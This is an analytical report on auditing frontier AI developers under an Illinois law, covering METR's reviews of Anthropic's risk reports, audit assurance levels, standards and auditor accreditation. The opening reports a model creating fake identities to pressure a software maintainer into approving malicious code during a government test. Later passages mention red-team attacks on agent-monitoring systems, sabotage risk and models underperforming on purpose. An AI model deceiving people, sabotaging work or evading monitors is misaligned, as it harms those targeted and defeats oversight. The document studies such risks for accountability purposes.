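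Government institutes also test models, and their tests can reveal behaviour that a review of documents would miss. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real person, who maintained a software project on GitHub, into approving malicious code. Anthropic disclosed the episode, and the institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute and Anthropic have also run trial evaluations inside secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a chip, so that neither had to hand over its material to the other. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had used only small systems that were not in production. Neither the UK institute nor its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and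 Innovation, audits whole companies, so their model tests would not replace an Illinois audit.

#### Reviews of a company's own risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to auditing, because they start from a claim. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by the models that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR asked for more evidence and received it in writing and in conversation, and both organisations revised their documents several times. METR judged that Anthropic's public reasons for its redactions justified them on balance.

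The next sabotage report concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed a version dated February 11 and a second version received on March 3, and it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis.

METR was much more critical of another Anthropic report, dated February 2026, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because other evidence,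 including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not do the research in question.

METR had non-public material, but it found these flaws mainly by reading the argument closely and knowing how such surveys go wrong. The case shows why a simple pass or fail would lose information. A company can be right about its risk for reasons its report fails to establish, and an auditor needs to be able to report both.

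#### Attempts to break the controls

Illinois auditors will have to assess internal controls, and METR has tested some such controls at AI companies by attacking them. In March 2026 it reported that one staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and published their results in October, also finding new weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but that METR has not verified this.

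An auditor who read only the two companies' documents would have learned that the monitoring systems existed, and might have given both full marks. Two people found out more in a few weeks. This is an encouraging sign of what outsiders can do, but it also suggests that auditors who review controls only on paper will often be too generous.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR went further between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews with employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

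METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

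Outsiders can't check most of this. In the opening note of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

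Anthropic also limited the work itself by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. It did this midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. An auditor with AAL-3 authority could have insisted on the check.

#### The August risk report

The same access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report from August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates"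 the acceleration.

Because 1.97 is less than 2, an auditor who checked the public sentence word by word could have passed it. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more, but it could make that criticism only because it had seen the private figures. Illinois forbids materially misleading statements as well as false ones, so its auditors may have to make similar judgements.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered the risk itself. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Whether a developer has crossed its own threshold is the kind of compliance question an Illinois auditor must answer, and a specialist team with eleven weeks of access could conclude only that it was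 plausible. Larkfield's rule about 400 questions is easy to audit because the score is a number. Real frameworks also contain thresholds that depend on a contested estimate, and for these an auditor may have to report that the evidence is inconclusive.

### Whether AAL-2 arrived on time

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting intellectual property. By the end of June, METR had published work that covered parts of AAL-2, but nothing that clearly covered all of it. The broadest effort was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It covered only one month and one type of risk, that AI agents used inside those companies might start operating outside their developers' control. METR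 stated that, apart from exceptions it marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The autumn assessment at Anthropic comes closer. It lasted months, and METR had internal records and interviews of the sort that AAL-2 requires. It still falls short in several respects:

- METR analysed benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the tests.
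- AAL-2 calls for gray-box access to key systems. Brinsa writes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.
- The work addressed the speed of research, and an AAL-2 audit would cover safety practices across much more of the company.

The forecast looks somewhat optimistic. By autumn, a few months late, one developer was giving outsiders roughly AAL-2 access on one question, but no published engagement amounts to a complete AAL-2 audit. However, Brundage and colleagues forecast only when such audits would be feasible, and perhaps nobody has tried to buy one. Companies may also have commissioned audits and kept them private.

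Access has been improving quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he supports the same idea. This access is still some way from AAL-3, because Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's autumn assessment.

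Deeper access also makes the auditor a more attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on devices that the developer monitors. The Illinois Act already lets developers insist on some such restrictions.

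The missing pieces matter less for an Illinois audit in 2028 than they might seem to. The company half of AAL-2 consists of reading records and interviewing staff, and METR has shown that outsiders can do both at a frontier developer. The technical half is further behind, but Illinois requires little of it. METR has not shown that it or anyone else can do this for every large developer in the same year.

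Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who contributed to METR's work on a recent AI hacking incident, doubts that verification is the most urgent job. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She wants outsiders to behave more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other experts could then judge the evaluators, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

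Cotra's objection is a strong reason not to expect an AAL-2 auditor to verify a company's whole argument that its models are safe. It is weaker against a compliance audit, because a claim like "staff ran this test before release" is precise enough to check. It also applies to a drawback of the redactions at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues would accept a redacted public report if the board, and sometimes a regulator, received the full one, but in Cotra's view this leaves outside scientists unable to judge whether the auditor reasoned well.

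### Which findings survive a year

Illinois requires an audit every year, as financial regulators do for company accounts. Frontier models change much faster than most companies' finances. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the length of task AI models can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. Over *t* months, the growth is

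2^(*t* / 3.6).

On that trend, the length of tasks the best models can handle doubles about 3.3 times a year, a roughly tenfold increase. If they could handle 27-hour tasks at the start of a year, their successors would handle tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the end of it.

A finding also ages while the auditor writes it up. If Larkfield's auditor stops collecting evidence at the end of December and takes three months to report, and Larkfield publishes the report 30 days later, task length will have grown by a factor of about 2.2 by publication. When the next report appears a year later, 16 months after the auditor gathered the evidence for the first one, the factor will be about 22. METR's review of the August risk report appeared almost four months after July 15, the date its conclusion applied to, which was long enough for task length to roughly double.

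These figures suggest that a finding such as "the model cannot do this" should expire, probably in much less than twelve months, though other findings last longer. The figures don't mean that a model becomes ten times as dangerous in a year, and the trend could slow down or speed up.

Findings about the past don't expire. If an auditor establishes that Larkfield ran its 400 questions before all five of its releases in 2028, that will still be true in 2035. The finding gradually becomes less informative about Larkfield's current practices, but it remains good evidence for a court or the Attorney General. Most of the conclusions Illinois asks auditors to reach are of this type.

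Governance and controls change slowly enough for a yearly check to make sense. Who has the authority to stop a release, how staff report incidents, and who can copy the weights usually stay the same until the company reorganises. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining such matters once or twice a year. But a control can keep operating after it has stopped being useful. If every new model answers nearly all of Larkfield's 400 questions correctly, staff can follow the procedure perfectly and learn nothing from the score. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. In a yearly compliance audit, auditors would record that staff ran the test, but might never mention that it no longer distinguished between models.

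Conclusions about what a model can do, or how risky it is, should expire when a new model replaces it. METR has worded some of its conclusions this way. In May, it agreed only that the risk was very low from Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", which excludes a stronger successor. Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low in February 2026 to low in August, according to The Next Web. An annual audit finished in February would have endorsed a rating that the company dropped six months later.

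For findings like these, Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews triggered by events such as a major training run, a release or a serious incident. METR published one such review in August 2026, which investigated how AI agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Settings change fastest. A company can turn a filter on or off, give a model a new tool, or route some users to a different version within minutes. Anthropic's contractor conversations went without the biological-weapons filters for eleven months, almost the whole time between two yearly audits. An auditor arriving at the end might have found the gap, or might have sampled other systems and missed it. Software that checked daily whether the filters were running on every system could have raised an alarm within a day, if someone had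 included the contractors' system in the list of systems to check.

Brundage and colleagues propose combining these checks through "live certification". Larkfield's certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and would be downgraded when one of them changed materially. Security certification and aviation already use variants of this approach. In AI, nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. A developer that changes its settings weekly would never hold a valid certificate if every adjustment counted, but a rule limited to new models would have excluded the contractor filters.

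Illinois has part of such a system, because developers issue transparency reports and risk summaries more than once a year. But the law doesn't require an outsider to check them until the yearly audit. Requiring an independent review at each release would close that gap but greatly increase auditors' work. For a developer with five releases a year, *f* in the capacity condition would rise from one to six.

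## Whether there are standards to audit against

More frequent reviews would help only if auditors had something to measure developers against, and Bos told the Illinois House that they don't. She used "standards" for two things. Conduct standards cover how much evidence auditors must gather, how they stay independent and what they report. Safety criteria set how safe a model or company has to be. A restaurant inspector similarly needs both a reliable way to take a fridge's temperature and a rule about how cold the fridge must be. Accountants have had general conduct standards for decades, but safety criteria for frontier models are much less developed.

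### Standards for conducting an audit

ISAE 3000, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is accountants' main international standard for checking anything other than past financial statements, such as sustainability reports. Under it, an auditor learns the subject, works out where a claim is most likely to be wrong, gathers evidence there, keeps records and states a conclusion with one of two levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", the auditor would write that Larkfield complied in all material respects. "Limited assurance" takes less work, and the auditor would write only that nothing had come to light to suggest it hadn't.

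American accountants mostly use the attestation standards of their professional body, the AICPA. These include a section on checking whether an organisation complies with legal requirements, which is close to what Illinois wants. But the Act uses the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards", which in American accounting is the name of the rules for auditing financial statements. A court would probably accept that the phrase can reasonably be read to cover the attestation standards, but no court has had to decide.

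The bill's history supports that reading. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, required auditors only to follow "best practices" and list any noncompliance they identified. The version the Senate passed ten days later added generally accepted auditing standards and had auditors assess "substantial" compliance and "material" deviations. These are accountants' terms, so the drafters probably expected auditors to borrow accountants' methods.

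Not every financial auditing practice applies to AI. An error in a company's accounts is material if it could influence the people who rely on them, and auditors often start from a percentage of profit to judge this. Nobody has an equivalent rule of thumb for judging whether it is material that staff ran a dangerous-capability test a day late.

The general standards also contain nothing specific to AI models. The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to fill part of this gap with AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. One of its rules bars people from taking part in an evaluation of a company if they or their immediate family members own shares in it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) calls for wider use of this rule. An Illinois auditor could adopt it too, since the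 Act bans a "financial interest" without defining the term.

In an open letter with over 100 signatories, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the Forum also asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Better ownership rules would still govern only how evaluators work, and would not help Larkfield's auditor decide what score on the 400 questions is too high.

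### The test for suitable criteria

Conduct standards do put one important limit on what an auditor can measure a company against. Under ISAE 3000, audit criteria must be *suitable*, which means they need five qualities:

- **Relevance:** the result helps readers make decisions. A rule about the font of Larkfield's safety reports would fail.
- **Completeness:** the criteria do not leave out anything likely to change those decisions. A biological-risk rule that covered only released models would probably fail if staff used stronger ones internally.
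- **Reliability:** different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "Delay the release if the score exceeds 50 percent" passes easily, and "delay the release if the score is worrying" does not.
- **Neutrality:** the criteria are free from bias. Larkfield could not count only the questions its model got wrong.
- **Understandability:** readers can tell what the conclusion means.

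The AICPA uses a slightly different list (relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness), but the idea is the same.

Auditors normally presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or a recognised expert body. They may also use criteria that the company wrote itself, provided they have checked those criteria for the five qualities and readers can see them. A published frontier AI framework can therefore serve as the criteria, even if no standards body has approved it. If the criteria are unsuitable, the auditor should normally decline the work. If the law requires the auditor to continue, the auditor may do so but cannot claim that the work complies with ISAE 3000.

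The test identifies vague rules better than reckless ones. If Larkfield raised its threshold from 50 percent to 90, auditors could apply the new rule as consistently as the old one. An auditor might still argue that the rule was incomplete, because readers want to know whether the model is dangerous and a score of 85 percent would not trigger it. But an accountant would need a biosecurity specialist's help to make that argument, and the specialist would have no agreed threshold to cite.

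### A concrete commitment and a vague one

Commitments in published frameworks vary widely in quality. One framework graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commits the developer to in-depth tests if preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". Staff must then try to draw out the model's full ability, for example by training it further or giving it tools. The framework also provides for outside input on the testing methods "as deemed appropriate". The graders scored it 25 percent for outside vetting and suggested making the input compulsory, naming the organisations that would provide it and setting criteria for their expertise.

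Suppose Larkfield adopts both commitments and releases five models in a year. For the testing commitment, the auditor would ask for three things for each model:

1. the dated results of the preliminary tests;
2. the record of who decided whether those results ruled out a danger, and why;
3. where they did not, the logs of the in-depth tests, showing which version staff tested and which techniques they used.

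If the record for the third model shows that staff could not rule out a danger, and no in-depth tests followed, the auditor can report a deviation without having an opinion about biological weapons.

The audit is harder if the third model got 47 percent on the preliminary test and staff decided that this *did* rule out a danger, because the framework sets no score for "rule out". The auditor can find out whether Larkfield had an internal cut-off and applied it to all five models, and can ask a specialist whether the decision was defensible. Two competent auditors might still disagree. So even a fairly concrete commitment is only partly auditable, though replacing "cannot rule out" with a score would fix most of the problem.

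For the outside-input commitment, the auditor would ask who decides what input is appropriate and request a record of each decision. If the chief risk officer had written five memos explaining why Larkfield needed no outside input, Larkfield would have complied, even if the reasons were weak. If there were no memos, the auditor might report that nobody had considered the question. Larkfield would reply that it had not deemed any input appropriate, and a finding of breach would be hard to defend.

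The auditor could still report a weakness in Larkfield's internal controls, because nobody has the job of making the decision and nobody writes it down. Illinois requires a detailed assessment of controls whether or not the developer broke a rule, so the vague commitment would still get some scrutiny.

### The terms NetChoice called undefined

Bos's separate complaint about undefined terms looks weaker beside the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text.

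| Term Bos quoted | In the Act's definitions or Section 10? | Effect on the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| "Unreasonable catastrophic risk" | No | None |
| Child safety risk, including "severe emotional distress" | No | None |
| "No meaningful human oversight" | Yes, within the definition of catastrophic risk | Helps determine which dangers the framework must cover |
| "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Yes, undefined | Auditor must choose a conduct standard and describe the method used |

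The two missing terms were also absent from those parts of the May 11 version, which predated Bos's testimony on May 26. Both terms appear in another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, introduced by Representative Daniel Didech. It would forbid a large developer from using or deploying a model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk". Perhaps Bos had this bill in mind, though she did not mention it.

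The Act uses the phrase about "meaningful" human oversight to describe one kind of catastrophe, in which a model without such oversight carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, and more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured or damage exceeds $1 billion. She quoted the phrase correctly but mistook it for a duty. She asked whether a human must review every decision, or every tenth, and said that no auditor could certify that oversight was "meaningful".

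What counts as meaningful oversight could still be unclear in borderline cases. Larkfield might leave a type of cyberattack out of its risk assessment because a user would glance at the model's plan once an hour, and its auditor would have to decide whether that was meaningful oversight. The auditor could state the interpretation it used and continue the audit.

Bos's strongest example is therefore "generally accepted auditing standards", which the general conduct standards partly address. She is right that nobody has written a complete set of standards for frontier model safety, but that does not mean an auditor has no recognised way to check whether Larkfield ran a test it had promised.

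### Whether the developer's own rules are enough

NYU Stern replied to the critics that auditors need only check a developer against its own framework. The suitable-criteria test supports this if the framework is precise. Brundage and colleagues' definition of an audit also allows it, since an auditor can verify a developer's own claims without an external standard.

One objection is that such an audit rewards vague frameworks. Illinois can fine a developer for failing to follow its framework, so every precise promise creates a legal risk. If Larkfield changes "staff must ask the model 400 questions before each release" to "staff may conduct such testing as they deem appropriate", its next audit becomes easier to pass without making the public any safer.

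The Act constrains Larkfield somewhat, because its framework must cover all ten required subjects and it would have to justify any material weakening in public, which might embarrass it. But neither rule sets a minimum level of precision for the framework.

The suitable-criteria test could give developers a reason to write clearer rules. An auditor working under ISAE 3000 or the AICPA's rules should not give a clean opinion on commitments too vague to judge consistently. If every reputable firm refused to audit Larkfield's framework, Larkfield would risk a penalty for having no audit. This depends on auditors following one of those standards, and the Act does not name either. A less scrupulous firm could describe its own method as best practice and sign the report. The emergency management agency could reduce this danger by naming the standards it considers acceptable for conducting audits,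 even in non-binding guidance.

Didech's bill would require a developer's safety plan to be good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if carried out successfully. Larkfield could not meet that test with a page of "may" and "as appropriate". But its auditor would have to decide what "unreasonable" means, which Bos said no auditor could do. The enacted law largely avoids her objection because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the framework is good enough. Legislators who want to require adequate frameworks will need safety criteria from somewhere else.

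### What outside standards cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is probably the best-known AI standard that a company can be certified against. It requires a management system for AI: a policy, assigned responsibilities, processes for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, reviews by senior managers and a way to correct failures. An annex lists controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it under the standard.

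This standard could help an Illinois auditor assess internal controls. But ISO wrote it for any organisation that develops or uses AI, including a bank with a customer-service chatbot, and each organisation sets its own risk criteria. Larkfield could therefore be certified whether it set its threshold at 50 percent or 90 percent. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, adds guidance on assessing an AI system's effects, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the certifiers.

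The Frontier Model Forum's papers are closer to the subject. Its August 2025 report describes a process in which developers assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then its safeguards, and explains how outsiders can help at both stages. It sets out how member companies approach this work "where appropriate". An auditor could use it to check whether Larkfield had skipped a stage that its peers consider normal, but not to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

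Several other groups have been working on standards, mostly for testing or for AI in general:

- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published a best-practice document in July 2026 on automated evaluation of language models.
- MLCommons (2026), an engineering consortium, announced an assurance programme meant to connect high-level standards with measured performance. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm are among its backers, and it is aimed at businesses that want to know whether AI systems are reliable.
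- The Linux Foundation created the Appia Foundation to write public specifications for showing that AI systems meet stated criteria. Its initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Creates the Appia Foundation to Establish Standardized Specifications*.
- NIST, the US government's standards institute, is drafting a text on testing and evaluating AI, which it plans to hand to a private standards organisation as the basis for a voluntary standard.

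Larkfield could meet an Appia specification and still break the Illinois law. Another founding member, Nemko Digital, describes conformity as "a technical result, not a legal status".

These projects weaken Bos's claim that neither standards organisations nor the industry has developed anything, but they do not supply the missing safety criteria. None appears to set a level of danger at which a frontier developer must stop. More consistent testing would not determine that level either. According to the UK AI Security Institute, participants in one discussion of evaluation practice pointed out that evaluations, such as public benchmarks, do not always measure risk.

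New standards can become part of Illinois audits without a change in the law. Section 10 requires each framework to describe how the developer approaches incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer does not have to adopt any particular one, but if Larkfield's framework commits the company to following the standard developed from NIST's draft, the auditor must check that Larkfield follows it.

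Kalkar and colleagues propose separating criteria that evaluators can already verify from those that still lack reliable methods, and phasing in obligations based on the second group as the methods improve. "Staff ran the test before release" belongs in the first group, while "the model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon" probably belongs in the second. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose when no validated method exists for a question, and to be able to report that the evidence is insufficient, because otherwise a developer could benefit from withholding information.

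Other industries require evidence that a measurement works before regulators rely on it. Kalkar and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration, whose guidance asks for data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose guidance covers comparing computer predictions of reactor accidents with experiments. Researchers can't run the equivalent experiment for Larkfield's questions by letting novices try to build weapons, so they have to use safer substitutes, such as harmless laboratory tasks, and then argue about how well those represent the real danger.

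### Who should write the standards

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim and colleagues argued that writing more auditing standards could do harm, because developers would face many inconsistent standards and ignore many of them. They proposed a permanent board that would develop auditing methods and keep revising them as AI changed. They drew on aviation, nuclear energy, accounting and pharmaceuticals. They also wanted auditors to examine the whole development process as well as the finished system.

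The worry about inconsistency looks reasonable, given how many groups now write AI standards. Illinois lets a developer choose which standards to build into its framework, so it can pick the least demanding. A board could decide which standards count. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would give some of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, including developing evaluation frameworks and standards. They also favour a standards-setting body, and would send it anonymised findings from many evaluations so that it could learn which methods fail.

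The largest developers could have too much influence over a board, because they have the most staff to send to its meetings and Appia's membership shows that they are willing to help write specifications. A single board could also settle too early on a poor method that competition between evaluators might have exposed.

Standards are also slow to write, with an ISO standard usually taking about three years. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks AI models can complete would double ten times in that period, growing by a factor of about 1,000. A list of approved tests could be useless by the time it is published. Rules about evidence, conflicts of interest and reporting would last much longer, so a board could write those first and revise the tests separately, perhaps several times a year.

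Illinois has no such board, but its emergency management agency must report to the legislature by January 1, 2029, and every year after that, with any changes it recommends to the Act. The first report may be due before the agency has seen many audits.

Detailed standards also encourage box-ticking. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation could become a commodity, with streamlined checklists replacing scientific rigour. If a standard asked only whether the developer had tested for biological risk, Larkfield could meet it every year with the same 400 questions, even after those questions had stopped distinguishing between models. The auditor would have followed the standard, and a competitor who spent another month investigating would cost more.

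Leaving everything to the auditor's judgement has the opposite drawback, since two auditors could examine the same evidence and disagree. A standard could reduce both problems by specifying what auditors must explain but letting them choose the tests. For example, it could require the auditor to explain why a test still distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones, and what result would have changed the conclusion. Larkfield's auditor would then have to write down that the 400 questions no longer distinguished them.

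## How auditors are trained and accredited

Larkfield's auditor could write that explanation only if someone on the team understood how such tests work. Someone else would have to know whether the company's records were complete, and a virologist might have to read the questions. Bos told the Illinois House that the field has no licensing and no broadly recognised certification, which leaves a developer with no easy way to tell who has these skills. She is right about frontier audits, but neighbouring fields license or accredit their auditors, and legislators have started to borrow from those fields.

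### The skills one audit needs

| Skill | Use at Larkfield | Who usually has it | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Judging whether staff drew out the model's full ability before recording a score | Machine-learning researchers | Practice in sampling records and writing formal opinions |
| Information security | Finding out who can copy the weights | Security assessors | Knowledge of how developers train and test models |
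| Biological and cyber expertise | Judging whether the 400 questions measure the ability to cause harm | Virologists, professional hackers | Training in audit, and sometimes in AI |
| Governance | Finding out whether the chief risk officer could really stop a release | Compliance lawyers, internal auditors | Enough technical knowledge to challenge an engineer |
| Audit method | Choosing what to check and deciding when the evidence is sufficient | Accountants | Knowledge of frontier models |

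Suppose Larkfield's log records that the new model answered 31 percent of the questions correctly on March 3. An accountant would confirm that the log is genuine and that the date falls before the release. She might not notice that staff gave the model no tools and little time to reason, which could have lowered its score. A model evaluator would probably spot this at once, but might look only at the logs Larkfield handed over. The accountant would get a list of all releases from a department that doesn't run the tests, and check that each one has a log.

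Different risks also call for different specialists, since few people could competently judge more than one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. His proposal appears in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill.

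A frontier audit needs a team, probably from several organisations. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining large firms with specialist AI evaluators and experts on particular dangers, but warn that such teams can dilute accountability. In Illinois the lead auditor must sign to certify the results, so an accountant in that role would be vouching for a virologist's judgement that she can't check herself.

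Accountants and technical testers have begun to work together on simpler products. Desai describes a service for AI agents that the AICPA and a company called AIUC have launched together. It combines the accountants' usual report on a company's security controls with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter.

The Illinois audit mostly requires knowledge of audit methods and governance. Auditors would need a model evaluator for some questions, but they would rarely need a virologist for long.

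### The ordinary chain of trust

A customer who sees a certificate on a company's website usually can't judge whether the certifier did a good job. Many industries deal with this through a chain of checks, which already works for AI management systems:

1. A standards organisation writes the requirements. For AI management systems these are in ISO/IEC 42001.
2. A certification body audits a company against the standard and issues a certificate, as Schellman did for Anthropic.
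3. An accreditation body checks the certification body. Its assessors review the certifier's procedures, watch its auditors at work and come back regularly, and they can suspend a certifier that falls short. ANAB does this in the United States, and has accredited Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001. The British equivalent is UKAS.
4. Accreditation bodies in different countries examine one another. Those that pass sign a mutual recognition agreement, so a customer in Japan can rely on a certificate from a certifier that ANAB accredited.

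Accreditation covers only a stated kind of work. ANAB's accreditation of a certifier for AI management systems, for example, does not extend to auditing Larkfield's compliance with Illinois law. No firm, however good, could obtain accreditation for the Illinois audit today, because nobody has written a scheme for it.

The existing accreditation system could accommodate a scheme for frontier AI auditors. ISO/IEC 17029 covers organisations that verify claims, and accreditation bodies already apply its principles to firms that check companies' greenhouse-gas figures. Checking those figures is closer to a frontier audit than certifying a management system is. Somebody would still have to specify which claims a frontier auditor should check and what the audit team must know.

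State boards license accountants under a separate system. They require examinations and supervised experience, and can revoke licences. If Larkfield hired an accounting firm, it would have a licensed auditor, contrary to the impression Bos gave. The licence would be good evidence that the firm could examine records and controls, but almost no evidence that it understood frontier models.

### The standard for AI certifiers

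ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). Accreditation bodies can judge certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006 (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006*, 2025).

ISO/IEC 42006 is largely meant to make certifiers show that their staff know about AI. BSI's description of the standard, *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), refers to a new certification market and to specific competence criteria for certifiers' personnel. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the subjects the standard addresses.

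Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 only slightly weakens the claim that AI has no accredited auditors, because the standard applies to certifiers of any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI. A certifier could meet it by employing people who understand the risks of a bank's lending software but have never tried to get dangerous information out of a model. For Illinois, accreditation would help to show that a firm could assess internal controls, but it would provide little evidence of whether the firm could judge a capability test.

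### Credentials for individuals

People can also earn qualifications of their own. The ones below differ a lot in how much experience they require:

- **ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit.** ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, launched this in 2025 for people who already hold an audit qualification, such as its own Certified Information Systems Auditor. That one normally requires five years of relevant work, though education can replace some of it. The AI examination has 90 multiple-choice questions on governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit techniques.
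- **IAPP's Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional.** The IAPP, an association that grew out of the privacy profession, requires no previous experience. Candidates sit a multiple-choice examination on AI, the laws that apply to it, and how organisations should govern its development and use. The IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study.
- **Lead-auditor courses for ISO/IEC 42001.** Training companies sell these to people who want to work for certifiers. They typically last five days and end with an examination.

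The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors brings together people from the AI industry, universities and civil society to develop ways of auditing algorithms, according to BABL AI, an auditing company whose chief executive is a founding member. Neither Illinois nor California requires auditors to belong to the association.

An accountant studying for these qualifications can learn what training data is, and an engineer can learn what counts as audit evidence. Candidates do not have to test a frontier model's capabilities in any of the three examinations, so a person could pass them all without ever having seen a model underperform on purpose. Many of METR's staff, with or without these credentials, could probably run Larkfield's capability tests better than Larkfield's own employees could.

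### Accreditation designed for frontier audits

Brundage and colleagues propose a programme that would recognise these skills separately. A foundation tier would cover AI systems, audit method and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, alignment, information security or biosecurity. The programme could also accredit organisations, based on their qualified staff and quality-control systems.

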